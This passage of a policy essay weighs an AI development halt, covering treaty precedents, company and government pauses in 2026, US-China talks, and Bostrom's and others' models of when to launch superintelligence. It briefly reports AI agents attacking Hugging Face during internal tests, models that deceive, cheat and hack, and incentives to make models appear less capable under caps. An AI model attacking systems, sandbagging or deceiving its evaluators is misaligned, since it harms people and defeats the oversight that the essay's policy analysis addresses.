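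### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has less power than the authority Baruch wanted. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can call on it to comply, withdraw the agency's help and report it to the Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and any permanent member can veto them.

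The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and in July the Council ordered it to suspend uranium enrichment. Iran refused. The Council began imposing sanctions that December, but Iran kept enriching and accepted strict limits only in a negotiated deal in 2015. The order came almost four years after an opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double nearly 12 times in that period.

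North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council's sanctions have made its nuclear programme more expensive but have not ended it, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

The IAEA is still useful because most countries comply, and its inspections give their neighbours some confidence that they do. But it mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons, while the five permanent members of the Security Council are allowed to keep theirs. A similar agency for AI could help stop a smaller country from building a secret data centre. But an AI halt would have to restrain the United States and China above all, and either could veto a Council order to stop.

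### The Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop trading these chemicals with non-members, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. From 1990, rich members also paid poorer ones to switch to alternatives. Every country in the UN eventually joined.

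The Protocol also gives its members something close to a power to order a stop. If the limits on a listed chemical prove too loose, members can tighten them by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. In practice, members have decided by consensus. A similar rule would suit an AI treaty, because its compute limits would have to keep falling and renegotiating the treaty each time would be too slow.

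When a member broke the rules, the others usually combined pressure with help. Russia missed the 1996 deadline to stop making CFCs. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

Giving up CFCs was much easier than giving up frontier AI would be. Manufacturers found substitutes, and a country that cheated gained little more than cheap refrigerants, whereas one that cheated on an AI halt might hope for lasting military superiority. Scientists can also detect CFC emissions by sampling the air, but they can't detect a training run that way. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

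Trade penalties work only if members control something that outsiders need. The United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips, so they could put severe pressure on most countries. But American chip controls have not persuaded China to stop developing frontier AI, and no group of countries can cut the United States off from chips that its own companies design.

### Two proposals from 2023

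In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Smaller models would be exempt, and each country would still decide for itself what an AI was allowed to say.

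This agency would have had more direct power than the IAEA, because it could restrict deployment itself. But the three men did not explain who would control it or what would happen if a government ignored it. They also suggested that developers, backed by the agency, might agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a cap of seven points a year would halve the pace. Companies near the cap would then have a good reason to make their models look less capable than they were.

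They opposed stopping altogether, partly because they thought it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. That serious objection also applies to their own limit, because an authority that lets capability grow by a fixed amount each year has to find anyone who secretly goes faster.

That October, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from developing it and share the benefits of MAGIC's work.

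MAGIC is closer to Baruch's authority than to the IAEA, because the international body would do the dangerous work itself. Members would no longer race one another through national projects, and they could stop development by instructing a single laboratory. But enormous power would be concentrated in that laboratory, and countries outside the consortium could still race. Neither proposal led to a treaty.

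### When companies stopped themselves

AI companies can stop their own work without asking anyone, and in 2026 two of them did so briefly. In August OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more tests. Rodriguez considers the decision admirable and expensive. But OpenAI alone decided when the pause would end, and it then released Astra despite its testers' doubts.

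Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November, delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

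Its third measure is a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, points out that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks even Anthropic's stated willingness to slow down is badly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He supposes, optimistically, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude will need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation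 would add up to 84 days. The legal minimum wait that Amodei proposes would bring the total to between 360 and 540 days, which might be long enough to learn something important. The real delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up half of it. Rivals did not wait for Anthropic, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would treat a pause lasting years.

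The competition also explains why Anthropic could pause in November after withdrawing its earlier promise to pause alone if its work became dangerous. A company can accept a delay of a few weeks if it chooses when the delay starts and ends. Promising an open-ended stop while competitors carry on is much harder. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

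Voluntary stops have worked in other fields. In 1974 leading biologists called for suspending some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the biologists with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves the way scientific rivals sometimes can, and OpenAI and Anthropic are in a position much closer to Boeing's than to the biologists'.

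### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all customers from both models, presumably because it could not quickly tell which ones were American. Its other models stayed available, and the suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 18 days.

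The Commerce Department used export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from going abroad. American rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description of it as a directive that cited "national security authorities". The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the department had issued the order, and calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

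Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and said officials had not given it detailed written support for their position.

Two days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI and that tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control should be mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models without any such public procedure.

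The suspension is strong evidence that the United States can stop a domestic company quickly. It needed no treaty or new law, and Anthropic complied the same day. The government can therefore respond to at least some emergencies in hours, while legislation takes years. But the department restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It also had no authority over Chinese developers, and foreign customers who lost access overnight had a new reason to want models that the US government could not switch off.

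Secrecy is also a problem, because when a government can suspend a model without publishing its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting the public or putting pressure on a company. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the government's security concerns undefined and describes the June order as part of a long, troubled relationship between Anthropic and the national security establishment. In February, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that the June order was a punishment.

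### What Amodei wants governments to do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued for slowing down because recursive self-improvement was starting and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

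He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because researchers would have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competition law can forbid such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons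 to a full pause. Amodei considered a global pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It prefers the comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because governments could not reliably detect those from a distance. By that standard, governments should begin by limiting large training runs, since they can at least count chips.

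In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A qualified agency could extend the proposal's 60-to-90-day waiting period, so it would have limited power to order a delay.

Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. It is a good question because only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on who takes part. If Amodei would oppose even a universal pause,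 better verification and China's willingness to join would not change his mind.

Other critics worry about who would gain power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would protect large companies from smaller competitors. It also notes that METR, one of the evaluators Amodei favours, gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

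These are good reasons for a government to choose and pay the evaluators, but not to do without them. Evaluators also need access as well as independence, and Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the more basic complaint that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

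### Washington and Beijing

The two governments whose agreement matters most have shown little interest in a halt. President Trump rejected the call in Amodei's essay within days, describing fear of AI as a "hoax" and saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had already endorsed the essay, so the companies were, unusually, asking for more restraint than their government wanted.

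On 23 September 2026 Altman, Amodei and other technology leaders warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI. The Council could not have ordered the United States to do anything in response. A year earlier the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international organisations to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. At home the administration has preferred voluntary measures. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, supports outside checks similar to the ones Amodei proposed, but no court can enforce it.

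Chinese commentators were suspicious of Amodei for different reasons. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called his plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The charge was easy to believe because, in the same essay, Amodei asked democracies to slow down and to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, partly by restricting China's access to chips. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before its June call for the option to pause.

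Even so, the two governments have begun to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about machines that outperform people. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

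In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for the channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

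Such a channel could speed up the response to a warning, and in a crisis it might keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it gives neither government the right to inspect the other or order it to stop. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two governments could agree to. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits.

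Before this, the United States and China had reached one narrow agreement, in November 2024, not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither had to give up anything it wanted, and no inspector checks compliance.

### Agreement without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries could still agree on much more. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that they need neither mutual trust nor shared values, because neither country benefits from losing control of AI. Wagman says they should decide in advance when to brake, rather than try to negotiate a permanent speed limit.

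The signals would have to appear before the dangerous ability does. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, unusual growth in computing power, and practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. If the agreed signals showed danger approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Nobody can verify this perfectly, so the aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and disadvantageous enough, that each side prefers to comply.

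An example with invented numbers shows when this could work. Suppose a country values a joint pause at 3, racing while the other side pauses at 2, a race between both at 1, and pausing while the other side races at 0. If it thinks the other side will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth

2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q.

Pausing is at least as good as racing when q, the chance that the rival pauses, is 50% or more. The country needs inspections good enough to persuade it that the rival will probably pause, but it doesn't need goodwill towards the rival. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, however, racing is worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q from pausing. Racing is then better however confident the country is that its rival will pause, and only penalties or timely detection can make a pause attractive.

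A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, sorts the possibilities in a similar way. Both countries may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the damage from losing control and the chance that there is any prize to win. In the model, the last case ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it gets fewer chips. If this is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more for a pause than tighter export controls.

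Wagman spent years in the international effort against money laundering and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which is not based on a treaty and cannot order countries to do anything. It assesses how well each country fights money laundering and publishes lists of those that do badly, and banks then treat those countries as risky. Many governments have changed their laws to get off a list. This has worked much less well on countries that can live with isolation, such as North Korea, and the task force has never listed the United States or China. A similar body for AI could probably discipline smaller countries, but the superpowers would still have to restrain each other.

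### Public opinion

Leaders might take the danger more seriously if their voters did. Rodriguez says two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so its result deserves some caution, but it is similar to Rodriguez's figure.

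Neither poll asked people what they would give up to slow AI down. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American data centres or leaves China free to continue. Trump rejected a slowdown although most Americans are uneasy about the pace, which suggests he does not expect to lose much support for doing so. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so public worry would have to influence them in other ways.

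## What delay would cost in lives and growth

The largest loss from slowing AI could be medical. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. If it did, faster development would save some people who would otherwise die during a halt.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He does not dismiss the danger; his 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a serious subject.

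### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it adds many healthy years. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance.

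The paper takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who already exist matter. On an impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might be born later also matter, so extinction is a far greater loss. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Suppose a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching gives people more years on average if

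(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97%.

This figure depends on AI ending ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also leaves out the choice most advocates of a halt favour, building superintelligence later. Bostrom acknowledges that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to want superintelligence eventually.

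### How long to wait

A second model therefore asks when to launch. Each person has a yearly risk of death m₀ before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and a much lower risk m₁ afterwards, set at 1/1,400. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks as safety research advances. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls at a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g), and the best time to wait is

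t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If this is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
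| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes the most sense when safety research is fairly slow but still useful. If the research is very fast, a short delay is enough to finish it. If it achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay while AI becomes hardly any safer.

The formula also gives the risk that remains at the best launch date. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the planner should launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but in that year about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch and lived for centuries.

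That result relies on a death rate that is much too high for the near future. A yearly risk of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Bostrom's figure fits an average of 40 remaining years only if the risk of death is the same at every age. Most deaths are among the old, and most people are young enough to wait. With the actual death rate in his formula, the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. For a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years, after allowing for people getting older in the meantime. His reasoning still holds, but some of the short waits in his table are too short.

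The best wait also depends on people's attitudes to time and risk. If they value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait at 50% initial risk and 1% yearly progress rises from zero to 29 years, because the distant centuries count for little. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and when Bostrom allows for this caution, the waits get somewhat longer.

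The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch, but someone with a terminal illness may die first. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier date. Someone who thinks that 70 years is a full life, and that more adds little, would favour a later date, because an early launch would risk the young losing years that the old have already had.

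### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may not advance at a constant speed. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work with weaker systems. After that, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects progress to speed up sharply and then slow down.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available, and safety research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause before full deployment is about four months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

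In another scenario, AGI is five years away, and research until then would remove 10% of the risk each year. If the initial risk is 20% and the planner could speed up development at will, she would skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system, because research reduces risk much faster once the system exists. Nobody could do this in practice, but the result explains Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

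The advice assumes that a finished system is harmless until its developers deploy it. The Hugging Face attack came from internal tests, so a developer that hurried to build AGI and then paused to study it could lose control of it before deploying it.

Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is but learns about the danger from tests. She launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing helps in both cases, but only if the people in charge act on the results.

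Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one they needed. Rules might add paperwork without reducing danger, and a recession could leave countries fighting over what they had. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But leads are only a few months long. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

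### Objections to Bostrom's model

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected mainly to what the model counts. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that people want things that a total of healthy years doesn't include, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. He also disliked the surgery comparison because he thought a patient's wishes should decide whether to operate, and the model uses a planner's calculation instead.

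In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the decision. He thought concern for family might roughly cancel out, since people who love their children would prefer to wait and people who love their ageing parents would prefer to hurry. Kulveit also predicted that others would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, and Bostrom admitted this was plausible.

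The forum user habryka objected to the person-affecting view itself, writing that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Bostrom answered that philosophers can learn from following one moral view at a time, even one they do not fully accept. He added that governments act more as if they care about living citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever be born. Habryka agreed about governments, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. His reply is convincing, and it means that even a modest concern for humanity's survival should lengthen the waits in the table.

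Another user, cousin_it, noted that the paper leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to a few people who control AI. If waiting made such outcomes less likely, that would be a further reason to wait.

Both sides can support more research into ageing. In the same discussion, Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine would make longer delays worthwhile. If people became safe individually and collectively, he thought that, on the person-affecting view, it would be better to develop AI much more slowly.

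### How much safety a year's delay must buy

A simpler calculation shows what a delay has to achieve. Its numbers are illustrative. About 60 million people die each year, and suppose advanced AI would have saved half of them. A year's delay then costs 30 million lives. If everyone dying means 8 billion deaths, the delay saves more lives than it costs when it cuts the chance of that happening by more than

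30 million / 8 billion = 0.375%,

or about 0.4 percentage points.

Whether a year of safety work can do that depends on how large the risk is. If the risk is 20%, the work only has to remove about a fiftieth of it. At 5%, it has to remove about a thirteenth, and at 1%, more than a third.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can change the break-even a lot. Suppose AI could cure diseases but not ageing, and the people it saved, most of them old, would live ten more years on average, compared with 40 for a typical person alive today. The break-even would then fall to about 0.1 points. If AI could also reverse ageing, an old person who died during the delay would lose as many years as anyone killed by AI. Nearly all 60 million deaths would then count in full, and the break-even would rise to 0.75 points. Whether the new lifespan is 200 years or 1,400 makes little difference, because people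 who died during the delay and people killed by AI would both lose it.

Counting future generations lowers the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay. If ten times as many people would live in the future as are alive now, extinction would mean the loss of 88 billion lives, and the required reduction falls to about 0.03 percentage points. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support more than 10²³ lives. At that scale, a reduction of less than a trillionth of a percentage point would justify the delay, and the deaths of people alive today would hardly affect the decision.

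Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that those future lives do not belong in the calculation. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth without intelligent life, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might build its own civilisation. AI would therefore replace humanity without ending the future, and the loss to count would be the 8 billion people alive now. This is a good reply to someone who cares only whether intelligent life continues, but it won't persuade anyone who cares what that life is like or wants people to be part of it. Barnett answers that nobody can predict whether a delay would improve the far future, so policy should rest on foreseeable effects.

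He would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one. The break-even calculation supports both judgments, since a decade's delay would have to reduce the risk by nearly four points to be worthwhile. Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would cause nearly a billion deaths, but at today's rate only about 620 million people would die in that time, and AI might not have saved them all.

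His disagreement with advocates of a halt is therefore mostly about facts. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce the risk, because planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through widespread use. He also sees no evidence that current models are only pretending to behave well, but he was writing in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The comparison with planes is also limited, because people can learn from a crash but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it.

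### When a pause removes most risk

A month's delay leads to about the same number of deaths whenever it comes, but it may improve safety much more at some times than at others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a second paper by the economist Li Gan, compares delays at different dates. Gan models an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. His main inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so his results illustrate the effect of timing rather than estimate the actual risk.

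In the model, a pause has two effects. Safety research continues and makes every later system less dangerous, but people remain exposed to the system they already have. The value of a short pause is

mA − w

per month, where m is the share of later danger that a month's research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the current system. All the danger is in units of cumulative hazard, which adds up over time. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to 1.386.

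At the start, A is 1.386, m is about 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces A by about 0.117. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Later pauses reduce the risk less, because less danger lies ahead and the current system is more dangerous to keep running. From about month 16, pausing makes catastrophe more likely.

Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's advice to pause late. The best date moves to about month nine if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later systems. Even then, the risk is 27% with a pause at month nine, compared with 30% with a pause at the start.

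Bostrom reaches a different conclusion because he expects a much bigger burst of safety progress at the end and no danger from a finished system before its launch. If developers are unsure about either assumption, the early pause looks better. In Gan's scenario, AI passes through the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, so a government that planned to pause late could easily act too late. If a late pause would have been better, pausing early loses only a few points of protection.

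The case for pausing does not depend on the 75% starting risk. With a starting risk of 5% and equally productive safety research, a month's pause at the start would still cut the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. The loss from a month's delay in the break-even example is only about 0.03 points. The pause stops being worthwhile if safety research is far less productive than Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how much this research reduces the risk.

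### How much growth is worth the risk

Delay would also cost people the wealth that AI could create. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

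Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point a 1% chance of losing everything cancels out a 10% rise in consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction over that period. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

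Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces deaths, because a rich person gains little from another car but a lot from more years of life. The case for hurrying advanced AI is therefore weaker if it rests mainly on economic growth than if it rests on curing disease.

Growth might also affect how safe people are. Jones argues that richer societies spend a larger share of their income on safety, which can make slower growth the better choice when new technology is dangerous. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the same idea to argue that faster growth could make humanity safer in the long run, by shortening the period in which people can build dangerous technology but cannot yet afford enough protection.

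### What people would lose if existing AI stayed in use

Most proposals for a halt, including the hardwired pause, would keep existing models running, so customers would keep today's coding assistants and chatbots but lose future improvements. Switching off existing models as well would cause a much larger and more immediate loss.

A halt on new training might benefit customers at first. In Gan's scenario, companies use 45% of their computing power to serve customers and most of the rest for capability research. The monthly value of AI services is the square root of the product of their quality and the computing power behind them. If a pause gave customers all the computing power, the value of their services would immediately rise by about 49%. Without a pause, better models would make the services more valuable than that after about 13 months. By month 18, the services would be worth less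 than half as much with a pause as without one.

Those chips could instead go to safety research, but customers would lose more. Gan looks for policies that keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling and delay AI by no more than a year. Among policies of the type he studies, the one that takes the least from customers reduces the value of their services by about half over two years, but by only 4.1% over five, because they later get the better models and much more computing power. If safety research might be only 69% as productive as he assumes, meeting the same ceiling reduces that value by 13% over five years, and customers get nothing for the first 30 months.

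These figures cover a delay of at most a year, so a ten-year halt would cost customers far more. They also leave out losses to investors and the businesses that build data centres. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, but companies that expected no better models for ten years would probably build less of it.

Keeping existing AI might also preserve some of the medical benefits. Guy Raveh, a reader of Barnett's essay, suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the development of large language models. Barnett replied that medical progress needs whole industries as well as discoveries. For example, more medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners needed a large supply of liquid helium that nobody yet produced. He thinks only general-purpose AI agents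 could do enough of this work to reverse ageing or cure cancer, and that the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, a halt on frontier AI would delay most of the cures. If specialised tools can do much of this work, fewer people would die because of a halt, and a smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

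## How a halt could itself raise risk, and how it would end

Delay has drawbacks even if a halt works as planned. Some critics also argue that a halt could make a catastrophe more likely. The size of this risk depends on the halt's design, and above all on how it ends.

### Compute overhang

During a pause on training, companies may keep buying chips to serve their customers. When the pause ends, they can use all of those chips for training. This stored-up computing power is called a compute overhang, and it could allow a single training run to advance AI by several generations.

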